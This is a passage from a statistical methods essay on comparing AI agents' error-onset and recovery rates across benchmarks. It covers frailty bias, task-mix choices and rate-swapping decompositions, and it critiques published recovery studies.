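$$\frac{T_k\rho_k}{\sum_j T_j\rho_j},$$

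where $T_k$ is the agent's steps in error on the held-out benchmark and $\rho_k$ is its predicted ratio to the reference agent. The baseline multiplies every term and cancels.

If the ratio on Y is 2.0, as it is on X, B's expected share of Y's 188 recoveries is $40/940$, or 8.0 recoveries, and B has 8. If the agents recovered equally fast, we would expect B to have 4.1. The rates from X would predict only 94 recoveries on Y in total, half the real number. X therefore predicts the ratio on Y exactly but the overall recovery rate badly. However, the log-likelihood for a ratio of 2 is only 1.5 higher than for a ratio of 1, because B's eight recoveries are too few to distinguish the two ratios clearly.

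This version of the test measures transfer to a benchmark on which the analyst has no data about the ratios. More often the analyst has some data and wants to know whether other benchmarks improve the estimate. The analyst can then split the held-out benchmark's tasks into two halves and predict recoveries in the second half twice, once from the first half alone (unpooled) and once from the first half plus all the other benchmarks (pooled). The better prediction is the one that gives the observed recoveries a higher likelihood. A model that pools the rates themselves can be tested the same way.

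Hardy and colleagues ran a related check on four outside benchmarks. They ranked models from the leaderboard data in two ways, by the model effects from their regression and by a simple average of benchmark scores. The regression's ranking agreed better with the outside results, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.79 against 0.46 for the simple average. They avoided overlap, for example by removing the leaderboard's small subset of SWE-bench Verified before predicting results on the full set. An analyst who holds out a benchmark should likewise remove any near-copies from the data used for fitting.

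The evidence from that check is limited. Three of the four outside benchmarks shared only six or seven models with the leaderboard, and every bootstrap interval for the difference between the methods included zero. Both methods also combined several benchmarks, so the check doesn't compare pooling with no pooling.

Rankings are also a poor test of ratios. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang et al., 2026) studies benchmarks that restart an agent from a checkpoint after a failure and record which recovery action does best. It proves that two equally costly actions with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 produce the same pattern of winners, at every sample size, as two with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. The ratio of success probabilities is 1.125 in the first case and 2 in the second. A pooled model could therefore predict every winner correctly and still get the ratios wrong,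 so the likelihood of the recoveries is the better score.

The analyst repeats the test with each benchmark held out in turn. The number of benchmarks limits the strength of the conclusion, however many runs each contains. With nine benchmarks, pooling would have to do better on at least eight for a simple sign test to reach the 5% level. That threshold is approximate because the fits share most of their data. The four moves need separate tests, since onset ratios might transfer between benchmarks even if recovery ratios don't.

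If the pooled model predicts one benchmark much worse than the rest, that benchmark's tasks may favour different agents, or its annotators may have defined errors or recovery differently. To find out which, the analyst can relabel a sample of its runs under the other benchmarks' rules. If the ratios then match the prediction, the labels caused the mismatch, and the analyst can relabel the remaining runs and keep the benchmark in the pool.

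## Adjusting for task difficulty and for which errors each agent makes

Two benchmarks can define errors and recovery identically and still give different recovery ratios for the same two agents. The recovery rate covers only runs in which the agent made an error, so it depends on which errors the agent makes. If a strong agent avoids the errors that are easy to fix, it is left with the hard ones, and its recovery rate will look low.

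Take two invented agents, G and H, that are equally good at fixing any given error. Both recover from slips, such as a mistyped file name, at a rate of 0.40 per step, and from misreadings of the task at only 0.025 per step. Both fail at 0.10 per step from either type. H makes as many misreadings as G but one eighth as many slips. On average, 100 runs of each agent give:

| | Errors | Steps in error | Recoveries | Recovery rate | Recovered share |
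|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G, slips | 80 | 160 | 64 | 0.40 | 80% |
| G, misreadings | 20 | 160 | 4 | 0.025 | 20% |
| G, all errors | 100 | 320 | 68 | 0.21 | 68% |
| H, slips | 10 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 80% |
| H, misreadings | 20 | 160 | 4 | 0.025 | 20% |
| H, all errors | 30 | 180 | 12 | 0.07 | 40% |

H's overall recovery rate is less than a third of G's. Even if H recovered twice as fast as G from both types of error, its overall rate would still be half of G's.

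The formula for the pass probability uses the share of an agent's own errors that it recovers from, so H's raw figure of 40% is the right one for predicting its results on similar tasks. It is not suitable for judging whether H is worse at fixing mistakes, or for predicting what happens when the mix of errors changes.

Medical statisticians face a very similar problem. *Estimating Treatment Effects in Complex Disease Dynamics* (Xu and Mansmann, 2026) discusses leukaemia patients who are due to receive a stem-cell transplant. Only those who stay well enough until the planned date receive one, so comparing treated with untreated patients partly means comparing healthier patients with sicker ones. Some statisticians have proposed comparing only the patients who would have survived under either treatment, but nobody can identify them, because each patient receives only one treatment. Agents are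 easier to compare because an evaluator can give two agents the same task, or even start both from the same error.

### What ReInBench contains

The best data on natural recoveries come from ReInBench, which Duan and colleagues published in October 2026. In its 1,259 runs, agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors. The desktop runs come from the public set OSWorld-Verified, with agents built on three models. The web runs come from GPT-5 using the SeeAct scaffold on the Online-Mind2Web benchmark.

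Two language models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, marked the errors independently. Three researchers then checked each one, and where the two models disagreed, they reread the whole run and settled the labels by discussion. Several of their rules affect the rates:

- An error starts at the first step where it appears in the log.
- Repeated failed attempts at a fix belong to the same error, but an error that returns after a verified recovery counts as a new one. An agent that keeps making and fixing the same slip therefore gets credit for several recoveries.
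- A run can recover by undoing the mistake or by taking another valid route.
- The agent need not have noticed the error. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the reviewers could find no step at which it did. One illustration is an agent that flips between two product pages without learning anything new, then simply picks the right product.

The reviewers could see the language models' labels while they worked, so an error that both models missed probably stayed out of the data unless a disagreement elsewhere in the run led to a full rereading. The web logs have no screenshots, so the reviewers had to confirm recoveries from action feedback and page-element data. The missing screenshots may explain part of the gap between web and desktop recovery rates (32.8% against 54.8%). Checks on the annotations removed 56 of the 360 sampled runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 21 of 360 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and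 13 of 356 for Kimi K2.5. If annotation failed most often on long, confused runs, the remaining data make Claude 3.7 Sonnet look better than it is.

| Desktop tasks | Runs | Errors | Errors per run | Recovered share | Recovered share on shared tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 588 | 1.9 | 45.6% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 343 | 1.0 | 65.9% | 64.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 271 | 0.8 | 60.9% | 52.7% |

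The shared tasks are those on which all three agents made errors. In the four-state model, the odds of recovery, $c/(1-c)$, equal $r/f$, so an odds ratio compares the ratio of recovery to failure between two agents. Relative to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the odds ratio for Sonnet 4.5 is 2.3 on both the full set of tasks and the shared tasks. For Kimi, it falls from 1.9 on all tasks to 1.4 on the shared ones.

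The change for Kimi is in the opposite direction from the example of H, since Kimi made the fewest errors but looks better on the raw share. Selection can therefore favour either agent, and an analyst can't correct for it by assuming that the stronger agent always has the harder errors. The shrinkage is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for the 1.9 would run from 1.4 to 2.5 even if every error were independent.

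The difficulty of a task also varied between the three agents. Duan and colleagues found that, of the shared tasks on which at least one agent recovered from all its errors, only one agent did so on 52.9% and all three did on 7.8%. Luck in single runs could explain much of this variation, but if some of it reflects real differences between the agents, one difficulty score per task will not fully adjust the comparison.

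The errors per run can't be converted to onset rates, because Duan and colleagues do not publish the number of working steps for each model. The counts also don't fit the four-state model directly. In that model an unrecovered error ends the run, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 320 unrecovered errors in 304 runs. Some runs must have contained more than one unresolved error at once, so merging overlapping errors for the transition table could change the comparison between AI models.

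GPT-5 made 201 errors in its 273 web runs and recovered from 66. It is the only model on the web tasks, it ran only under the SeeAct scaffold, and it has no desktop runs, so no regression can isolate its effect. Its low recovery rate could come from the model, the scaffold, the web tasks or the missing screenshots. The web runs can still help estimate the effects of variables that differ within them, such as how recovery changes as an error gets older.

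### Why one recovery rate per agent isn't enough

Agents in ReInBench usually recover quickly or not at all. They typically noticed an error within about one step, and on desktop tasks they completed 73.3% of recoveries within two steps of noticing. But these times cover only the errors that ended in recovery, and calculating a recovery rate also requires counting the steps agents spent in errors they never fixed.

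Suppose agents fix 60 of 100 errors two steps after making them and never fix the other 40, whose runs end 20 steps after the error. The recovery rate is 60 recoveries in 920 steps, or 0.065 per step. At that constant rate, agents would fix only 13% of the errors within two steps, compared with the actual 60%. A baseline with separate rates for the first two steps and the later ones gives 0.30 and zero, which fits the data better.

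Another solution is to use the recognition labels to split the error state into unnoticed and noticed errors, so that noticing has its own rate. A scaffold that shows error messages more clearly might raise that rate without changing how fast agents fix the errors they have noticed. The model would also need a direct move from unnoticed errors to working, to account for the 172 recoveries without visible recognition.

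In Xu and Mansmann's simulations, models with a single clock that runs from the start of the study could be biased when a patient's risk changed abruptly after an event such as a transplant. One of their alternatives restarts the clock at each event and also lets the time of the event affect later risk. For agents, this means adding the step at which the error began as a covariate alongside the error's age, because an agent has less earlier work to repair after an error at step 3 than after one at step 60.

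A constant recovery rate also fits repeated errors poorly, since agents recovered more often from repeats of an error type they had already fixed than from other later errors. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned, but the same pattern would appear without any learning if some error types were easier to fix than others. Recovery speed is another test. Duan and colleagues paired each recovered error with every later error in the same run, which gave 200 pairs of the same type and 413 of different types. When both errors ended in recovery, the later one took no more steps than the earlier one in 79.4% of the same-type pairs and 52.5% of the different-type pairs.

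This comparison is weaker than it seems because ties count as "no more steps". If every recovery had the same constant chance of success at each step and a median of two steps, the later recovery would take no more steps than the earlier one between 59% and 67% of the time. The 79.4% is above that range, but it could come from easy error types that agents always fix in one step, which produce many ties. The 52.5% is below the range, so it gives no sign that recovering from one type of error speeds up recovery from another.

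The pairs also overrepresent runs with many errors. Five errors in a row that all end in recovery give ten pairs, while two give one. A regression avoids this by giving each step in error one row. It can include the number of earlier recoveries from the same type of error and an effect for each combination of task and error type. The number of earlier recoveries then measures learning, and the task and error type effects adjust for some errors being easier to recover from.

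### How mixed difficulty looks like a changing rate

A frailty, such as a task's unrecorded difficulty, can make constant rates look like changing ones. Suppose that an agent falls into error at 0.02 per step on half of its tasks and at 0.10 on the other half, and that neither rate ever changes. At the first step, the average onset rate is 0.06. After 20 steps, 67% of the runs on the easy tasks are still free of errors, but only 12% of those on the hard tasks are. The hard tasks now make up just 15% of the error-free runs, so the average onset rate among these runs is

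$$0.15\times0.10+0.85\times0.02=0.032.$$

The average has fallen by almost half even though no task's rate has changed. An analyst who plots onset against step number might conclude that agents make fewer errors once they have settled into a task. The same process makes recovery seem to slow, because the unresolved errors are increasingly the hard ones.

Frailty also distorts the ratios between agents. Suppose that a second agent errs twice as often on every task, at rates of 0.04 and 0.20. The ratio of the average rates is 2.0 at the first step but falls to 1.4 after 20 error-free steps, because nearly all of the second agent's runs on hard tasks have gone wrong by then. A regression with no task term that follows each run to its first error or to step 20 gives a ratio of 1.7. This bias occurs even in a balanced design, where both agents attempt the same tasks equally often. Ratios usually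 shrink toward 1, as in Jansen's simulations with an unrecorded patient trait.

With one run per task, the data can't distinguish between a mixture of constant rates and a single rate that falls over time, but repeated runs of the same task can. In the example, 39% of runs are free of errors after 20 steps. If all tasks were alike and the rate fell over time, two runs of the same task would both be error-free 16% of the time ($0.39^2$). With the mixture, both are error-free 23% of the time, because an easy task is likely to go well in both runs. Several errors within one run give similar information about recovery, provided that the task's difficulty affects recovery from all of them.

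### The half-life of an agent

This problem is central to a debate about how agents fail on long tasks. METR, a research organisation, gives agents tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a human needs, and estimates the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human time. Success then halves with each additional half-life $T_{50}$:

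$$P(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

If an agent fails at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task squares its chance of success, and the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 of its half-life, the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated these lengths at 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord took the rough fit as indirect evidence that a task is a long chain of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents "are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes".

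The conclusion about recovery doesn't follow from a constant rate. In the four-state model, a run makes errors it will never recover from at rate $e(1-c)$ per working step. This rate is 0.01 both for an agent that errs at 0.05 per step and recovers from 80% of its errors and for one that errs at 0.01 per step and never recovers, so both have a half-life of about 69 working steps.

Ord's hypothesis soon faced a challenge. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

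$$P(t)=e^{-(t/s)^\kappa},$$

in which the failure rate is constant if $\kappa=1$ and falls with length if $\kappa$ is smaller. Every estimate of $\kappa$ was below 1, at about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best AI models. This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton was more cautious, since longer tasks also tend to be harder and METR's own logistic curve fitted about as well.

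Neither analysis separates a falling rate within each task from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, although Ord's 2025 paper describes that possibility in a footnote. In November 2026, Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out what METR's data can show. In that paper's model, the chance of passing a task of length $t$ is

$$p=e^{-Z(t/s)^k},$$

where $Z$ is the task's frailty and $k$ describes how the failure rate changes within a task. It falls if $k<1$ and rises if $k>1$. Ruiqi Zhao proves that if the curve across tasks is a Weibull with shape $\kappa$, it is consistent with every $k$ of at least $\kappa$. A curve with $\kappa=0.6$ could come from tasks with falling, constant or rising failure rates. In a simulation where every task had a constant failure rate, the usual fit gave $\kappa=0.53$, which an analyst would have read as a steep decline.

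Pairs of runs supply the missing information. If two runs of a task are independent, the chance that both pass is

$$p^2=e^{-2Z(t/s)^k}=e^{-Z(2^{1/k}t/s)^k}.$$

Passing a task twice is therefore as likely as passing a task $2^{1/k}$ times as long once. This factor is two if the failure rate is constant, less than two if the rate rises during a task, and more than two if it falls.

METR has released two sets of individual run results, TH1.0 and TH1.1, which share 155 tasks. No model's 95% interval for $1/k$ lay entirely above 1 in any of the main analyses, so repeated runs give no evidence of declining failure rates. The intervals for the five strongest models in TH1.0 (o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) all lay below 1 in the base analysis and in seven of its eleven variants. In the other four variants, such as one limited to tasks of four hours or less, only three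 or four of the five did. The base estimate for GPT-5 was 0.27 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.48), so passing a task twice was about as likely as passing a task 1.2 times as long once.

These results depend on several assumptions, and the paper calculates what happens when some of them fail:

| Violation | True $1/k$ | Estimated $1/k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of a task have a correlation of 0.1 beyond its difficulty | 0.5 | 0.37 |
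| Evaluators repeat hard tasks more often | 1 | 1.14 |
| Evaluators repeat easy tasks more often | 1 | 1.73 |
| Analysts drop tasks that all or no models solve | 1 | 1.69 |

Correlated runs are the most worrying because they make the failure rate seem to rise. A shared server fault could cause them, so Ruiqi Zhao repeated the analysis with pairs of runs from different batches. With these pairs, the intervals for all five TH1.0 models were below 1. In TH1.1, only five of the ten strongest models had enough such pairs, and three of those five had intervals below 1. On the TH1.1 tasks where METR timed humans instead of estimating the time, none of the ten models had an interval below 1. The intervals are not corrected for the number of tests.

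Treating $k$ as a change in the failure rate within a task also assumes that a task of length $t$ is like the first $t$ minutes of a longer one. This can't be tested with METR's data, because METR never observes one task at several lengths. A value of $k$ above 1 might mean that errors compound as a run goes on, or that difficulty for an AI model grows faster than human time. The evidence against falling failure rates is therefore stronger than the evidence for rising ones.

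Step-by-step logs make this assumption unnecessary because they record when each error in a run occurred. They don't remove the frailty problem, so they should still contain several runs of each task. An analyst also shouldn't drop tasks because of their outcomes, even if a task that every agent passes seems uninformative.

### Ways to compare agents on the same errors

Analysts can make recovery rates more comparable in four main ways.

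| Method | What it makes equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tasks | The tasks | The errors within a task |
| Matching by error type | The broad type of error | Difficulty within a type |
| Task effects in the regression | Average task difficulty | The errors within a task |
| Injected errors | The error and the history before it | How well the error represents the agent's own |

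The simplest method is to compare agents' recovery only on tasks where all of them err, but the number of such tasks falls quickly as agents are added. If three agents err independently on 80%, 60% and 10% of tasks, all three err on only about 5%. Because these tasks are selected for errors, they are also unusually error-prone, and results on them may not hold for the rest.

Matching errors by type removes the difference between G and H, whose rates are equal within each type. It needs labels that capture what makes an error hard to fix. *GTAGym* (2026), a benchmark of video-game tasks, provides suitable data. Its annotators sorted the first error in 565 of 900 runs into four categories, and two of these, calibration and regulation of movements, made up 63.2% of the errors. The GPT models Astra and Sol resumed progress within ten decisions after 65.7% and 49.3% of their first errors, against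 21.6% to 25.6% for the other four models. Each model was recovering from its own errors, so the gap may partly reflect which errors each one made. Comparing the models within each category would show how much of the gap remains.

Analysts could also match on a predicted chance of recovery. Duan and colleagues trained a system, ReCoF, to predict at the moment of an error whether the agent would recover, using the task and up to five steps of context. It was right for 74% to 77% of the test errors, depending on the model, so the context contains information about difficulty. For matching, the prediction would have to leave out the agent's identity and reasoning, because otherwise the adjustment would remove the skill being compared.

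Task effects, such as the random effects in the hierarchical model, keep all the data. If tasks that cause many errors are also hard to recover from, a strong agent's few errors will mostly come from hard tasks. The model can account for this only if each task's effects on onset and recovery can correlate. In the brms formula, this means replacing the double bar for tasks with a single bar. The model can then use the onset data to estimate which tasks are hard and adjust the recovery rates accordingly. Task effects still don't adjust for differences between errors on the same task, such as a slip and a misreading.

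Injected errors give every agent the same starting point. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) uses 10,626 cases, some from real runs with errors and others made by inserting one of 14 types of error into correct runs. Each model receives a partly completed plan with the tool results so far, and must diagnose the problem and revise the plan. A language model then scores the response for structure, diagnosis and replanning. Its scores were identical to human scores 81% of the time.

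The gap between GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash depended on the type of error. When the error was recent, they scored 32.8 and 54.4 out of 100 for replanning after a wrong parameter, a gap of 22 points. After a wrong tool name, they scored 16.8 and 52.8, a gap of 36 points. A regression that gives each model one ratio for all types of error would therefore describe this comparison badly, and the estimated ratio would change with the mix of errors.

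The size of the differences also depends on what counts as recovery. On cases with a recent error, average scores ranged from 41 to 69 across the models, but 89% to 95% of the revised plans led to a completed task. Guan and colleagues used simulated tools, which may be more forgiving than real ones. Each score is for a single response and doesn't count steps in error, so the scores can't be converted to recovery rates.

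Inserted errors may also differ from the ones an agent makes itself. An agent might easily notice a mistake it would never have made, or miss one that matches its own misunderstanding. *AndroidFlux* (2026), a benchmark of mobile phone tasks, can test this because it restores the phone to the point just after a real error and lets either the agent that made the error or a different one continue. If agents recover better from other agents' errors than from their own, results with inserted errors will overstate natural recovery.

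Restoring a run exactly can be difficult. In 15 *AndroidFlux* runs, replaying the recorded actions did not reproduce the error, so the researchers had to rebuild the phone's state by hand. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), which studies agents that operate computers, replays each sequence of actions several times and keeps only the sequences that succeed every time. This makes the starting points reliable but probably removes the least predictable software, where recovery may be hardest.

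Some errors can't be undone, and they need their own label. *SecondChance* (2026) restores agents to the same state and history after a mistake and varies how much help they receive, from a one-sentence notice that an earlier action was wrong to a full plan. It includes 18 starting points from a benchmark of customer-service conversations. The researchers demonstrated a complete recovery from only four of these and did not know whether one was possible from the other 14. If an analyst counts the time after an irreversible error as time at risk of recovery, every agent's recovery rate falls, and it falls most for agents that make few other errors.

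The same approach can isolate the effect of a scaffold. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026), the scaffold leaves the task unchanged but gives the agent an outdated observation or none at all. It then either lets the agent continue or intervenes by fetching the current observation or asking the agent to rethink its plan. Because both versions start from the same state, the difference between them measures the intervention's effect, including cases where it turns a success into a failure.

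Injected errors and ordinary runs are most useful together, because injected errors give the recovered share for each type of error and ordinary runs show how often each agent makes that type. For G, 80% of errors are slips and 20% are misreadings, so the overall recovered share is $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$. For H, only a third are slips, which gives 0.40. An evaluator can then see that H's lower share comes entirely from the types of error it makes, and can predict how the share would change on tasks that cause more slips.

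## Comparing agents on fitted rates

Once a regression accounts for differences between tasks and errors, the analyst can use its fitted rates to compare agents. The analyst chooses a single mix of tasks for all agents, calculates each agent's rates and pass rate on that mix, and repeats the calculation to reflect the uncertainty in the fit.

### One mix of tasks for every agent

Take two new invented agents, J and K. Both pass at 0.05 per working step and fail at 0.10 per step in error.

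| | J, routine tasks | K, routine tasks | J, hard tasks | K, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error onset rate | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Recovery rate | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.033 | 0.10 |
| Pass probability | 91% | 83% | 40% | 50% |

K errs twice as often as J on routine tasks but recovers three times as fast on hard ones. If 80% of the tasks are routine, J passes 81% and K 77%. If only 20% are routine, J passes 50% and K 57%. Someone who picked the mix after seeing these results could make either agent look better, so the analyst should fix it in advance, preferably to match the work that the agents will do.

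The analyst should calculate the pass rate for each kind of task first, then average. With equal numbers of routine and hard tasks, this puts K ahead by 67% to 65%. Averaging each agent's rates first and putting the averages into the pass-probability formula would put J ahead by 69% to 68%. Deng, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the recommended order to compare a drug with a placebo in *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data*. They calculate each patient's risk from that patient's own characteristics, then average over all patients in the trial.

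If the ratio between two agents' rates varies by kind of task, a single overall ratio also depends on the mix of tasks. If J and K each spent half of their working steps on each kind, their onset rates would be 0.06 and 0.07, a ratio of 1.2. Averaging the two onset ratios on the log scale gives 1.4, because it gives routine tasks, where errors are rare, as much weight as hard ones. When the ratios differ this much, it is better to report a separate ratio for each kind of task.

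Agents given the same mix of tasks can still make different mixes of errors, so the analyst should also average recovery rates over fixed shares of error types. With G's mix of errors, H would recover from 68% of its errors, the same share as G.

### Intervals and probabilities

For every draw from a hierarchical fit, the analyst calculates the ratios and pass rates on the chosen mix. The middle 95% of the results form an interval, and the share of draws in which B's rate is higher than A's is the probability that it is higher. Approximate formulas give nearly the same answers for A and B, with 75 runs each:

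| | A | B | B compared with A (95% interval) | Probability that B's is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error onset rate | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.0 times (1.4 to 2.8) | Over 99.9% |
| Recovery rate | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3.0 times (1.9 to 4.7) | Over 99.9% |
| Failure rate from error | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 times (0.6 to 1.7) | 50% |
| Pass rate | 67% | 67% | 0 points (−15 to 15) | 50% |

Agent A is almost certainly better at avoiding errors and agent B at recovering from them, but either could have the higher pass rate. Clustering by task would usually widen these intervals.

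The pass rates in the table are no more precise than the ones anybody could get by counting passes. Let $W$ be an agent's working steps. Then $s$ is the number of passes divided by $W$, and $e(1-c)$ is the number of failures divided by $W$. In the formula for $P$, the $W$ cancels:

$$P=\frac{s}{s+e(1-c)}=\frac{\text{passes}}{\text{passes}+\text{failures}}.$$

If the regression model gives each agent its own rates and every run finishes, the pass rate implied by the fitted rates equals the observed pass rate. The two pass rates can differ when the regression model shares information between agents or when some runs are censored. A large gap is a reason to check the regression model, but agreement is not evidence that the error labels are right.

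*Agent-Diff* uses a bootstrap to calculate similar probabilities. The bootstrap gives every task a random weight, applies the same weights to runs with and without documentation, and recalculates the difference 10,000 times. Relevant documentation raised the average pass rate by 7.0 points, with a probability of 1.00 that the effect was positive. It raised the average score by 2.4 points, with a reported probability of 0.73. The 0.73 is the average of the nine models' separate probabilities, so the probability that the average effect is positive could be much higher. If nine independent estimates each had a probability of 0.73 of being positive, their average would be positive with a probability of about 0.97.

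Comparisons of many agents often give each one's probability of being the best, which can favour agents with little data. Under the gamma prior used earlier, agent E (30 recoveries in 120 steps) has an estimated recovery rate of 0.246. Suppose five other agents each recovered twice in eight steps, giving each an estimate of 0.222. E has the highest estimate but only about a 14% probability of being the best, compared with 17% for each of the others, because their wide intervals include rates well above E's. Pairwise rate ratios, reported with intervals, are harder to misread.

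### Splitting a pass-rate difference by swapping rates

To see how much each rate contributes to the pass rate, an analyst can replace one agent's rate with another's and recalculate. Agent A would pass 80% of the time if it recovered at agent B's rate, and B would pass 50% of the time if it recovered at A's rate. With 75 runs each, the 95% intervals are about 70% to 87% and 39% to 61%.

These two swaps give different values for the same improvement in recovery. It adds 13 points to A's pass rate, but B would lose 17 points without it. Recovery is worth more to B because B errs twice as often. The same thing happens when the analyst splits a difference between two agents into parts. Agent C passes 95% of the time, 29 points more than A, because it errs a fifth as often and recovers three times as fast. Changing A into C one rate at a time gives these gains, in percentage points:

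| Order of the swaps | Gain from C's error onset | Gain from C's recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Onset first | 24.2 | 4.3 |
| Recovery first | 15.2 | 13.3 |
| Average of the two | 19.7 | 8.8 |

Once A has C's low onset rate, few errors remain for better recovery to fix, so each rate's contribution depends on the order in which A's rates are changed to C's. A rate's average contribution over all possible orders is its Shapley value, introduced in Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper on dividing the gains of a game among its players. The Shapley values of all the rates add up to the whole difference in pass probability. With four rates there are 24 orders, but the analyst only needs the pass probability for 16 combinations of rates.

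The order of the onset and recovery changes matters less on the odds scale. The odds of passing are $(s/e)\times 1/(1-c)$, so in moving from A to C, the change in onset multiplies them by 5 and the change in recovery by 2, whichever comes first. This works for one kind of task at a time, because averaging pass probabilities over easy and hard tasks brings back the dependence on order. Splitting $c$ further into $r$ and $f$ also brings it back.

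A step limit also changes the result. With a limit of 20 steps, if A recovered at B's rate, its pass rate would rise only from 50% to 55%, because some of the rescued runs would reach the limit before finishing. The limit used in a calculation should match the one the agents will face.

Deng and colleagues swap rates between the two arms of LEADER, a trial in which 9,340 people with type 2 diabetes received either the drug liraglutide or a placebo. Patients could have a cardiovascular event, a microvascular event (damage to the kidneys or eyes), both, or neither before dying. Liraglutide added 0.36 months of survival over 54 months (standard error 0.18). Giving the placebo group only liraglutide's rate of first cardiovascular events, fatal or not, produced the same gain. Starting from the liraglutide group instead gave 0.35 months. Swapping the rates of other deaths had no detectable effect.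 The equivalent for an agent would be a new scaffold that helps almost entirely by preventing errors. The order in which rates were swapped barely mattered in LEADER because the effects were small, but differences between agents are often much larger, so order could matter more.

### What a swap can mean causally

A calculated swap of recovery rates doesn't show what would happen if one agent gained the other's ability to recover. Deng and colleagues describe their swaps as contrasts between hypothetical processes, and say that a mixture of rates from two arms isn't an intervention on a biological mechanism. The borrowed rate is an average over the patients at risk in its original arm, who may differ from the patients it is applied to.

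G and H show how misleading this can be. Replacing H's average recovery rate with G's would raise H's predicted pass rate from 82% to 90%, although G has no skill that H lacks. The replacement would make sense only within each type of error, where it would leave the prediction unchanged.

Deng and colleagues also point out that a treatment may affect a transition even when the swap shows no effect, because a change in who is at risk can cancel it out. A better scaffold might help an agent recover from every kind of error but also prevent the easy ones, leaving the average recovery rate unchanged. To check for unrecorded differences between patients, they repeated the analysis with a shared frailty, and the effects moved by at most 0.03 months. An analyst of agent logs could run the same check with task frailty.

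Applying the paper's method to agents requires checking two of its conditions. A transition that is possible in one arm must be possible in the other, so a scaffold that ends every run at its first error has no recovery rate to substitute into the other arm. The model also assumes that patients enter each state at most once, whereas agents return to working after every recovery. The four-state formula for $P$ allows these returns only if the rates don't depend on the run's history. Otherwise the analyst has to simulate whole runs.

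The calculated swap can be tested directly on agents, which would be difficult with patients. Deng and colleagues suggest randomising patients again when an event occurs. Similarly, an evaluator could let A work until it errs, give the run to B until the run recovers, and then return it to A. If the pass rate came close to 80%, the calculated swap would have predicted the result of a real intervention. *AndroidFlux* already supports the first of these handovers on phone tasks.

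### Whether recovery predicts success

*Coding agents don’t need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026), from the data company Snorkel AI, covers 1,805 runs by eight models on 99 coding tasks, in which a language model labelled about 4,000 errors. Passed tasks had 2.09 errors on average and failed tasks 2.71, but agents recovered from 95.0% of the errors in passed tasks and only 73.5% in failed ones. Snorkel AI concludes that recovery, not error avoidance, is the key difference between passing and failing.

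The comparison can't support that conclusion because it sorts runs by their outcome. An unrecovered error usually causes a run to fail, so recovery will look better in passed runs whatever the agents' abilities. In the four-state model, an agent recovers from the same number of errors on average in its passed and failed runs, and each failed run has one additional unrecovered error. Snorkel's figures fit this pattern closely. Multiplying errors by recovered share gives 1.99 recovered errors per task in both groups, and there are 0.10 unrecovered errors per passed task and 0.72 per failed task. Agents that differed only in how often they err would produce the same pattern.

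The figures for individual models are more useful:

| Model | Errors per task | Recovered share | Unrecovered errors per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.09 | 87.0% | 0.27 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 3.04 | 83.5% | 0.50 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 2.97 | 70.2% | 0.89 |

Qwen left 1.85 times as many errors unrecovered as Opus. It made 1.45 times as many errors, and the share it failed to recover from was 1.27 times as large, so error avoidance accounts for more of the gap. Between Nemotron and Opus, recovery accounts for more (a factor of 2.29, against 1.42 for the number of errors). The labels need some caution because Snorkel AI classes 42.0% of Nemotron's errors as fatal and 70.2% as recovered, so at least 12% must have been labelled both.

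*SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* (2026) tests agents on business spreadsheets and shows that they can recover from visible errors and still fail the task. Among the Template tasks in which MiniMax M2.5 made at least one error, it fixed an error in 72% but passed only 7%. On financial modelling, the figures were 47% and 9% for MiniMax M2.5, and 50% and 45% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The benchmark paper interprets the drop as a sign that MiniMax patches the immediate problem when the rest of its solution is already too far off track. MiniMax's overall pass rates support a simpler explanation, that visible errors had little to do with whether it passed. It passed 7% of all Template tasks and 8% of all financial modelling tasks, almost the same as when it had made a visible error. Passing requires every cell of the workbook to be right, and a formula that refers to the wrong row may run without raising an error.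 Opus also failed most often through mistakes of this kind, by not inspecting the spreadsheet enough or changing the wrong cells. Fixing "at least one" error is a weak measure of recovery, because an agent that fixed one error out of five would count as having recovered. The benchmark results have no error bars.

The most careful evidence comes from GraceBench, a benchmark of 169 tasks on Android apps. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) mapped each app as a graph of screens and marked the routes that led to the goal. They counted a step that left those routes as a deviation and a return to them as a recovery. AI agents labelled the steps in 3,718 runs by eleven models, and human experts checked a 10% sample.

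Zhang and colleagues measured the link between returning after a deviation and success by recording whether the agent returned within three decisions of each run's first deviation. Among 2,230 runs, those that returned were 10 percentage points more likely to succeed (95% interval 6 to 14), after adjusting for the task, the instructions, the model, the time of the deviation and the progress made before it. In a stricter comparison of matched runs, 26% of those that returned succeeded, compared with 13% of those that did not. Among runs that returned, a faster return made no clear difference to success.

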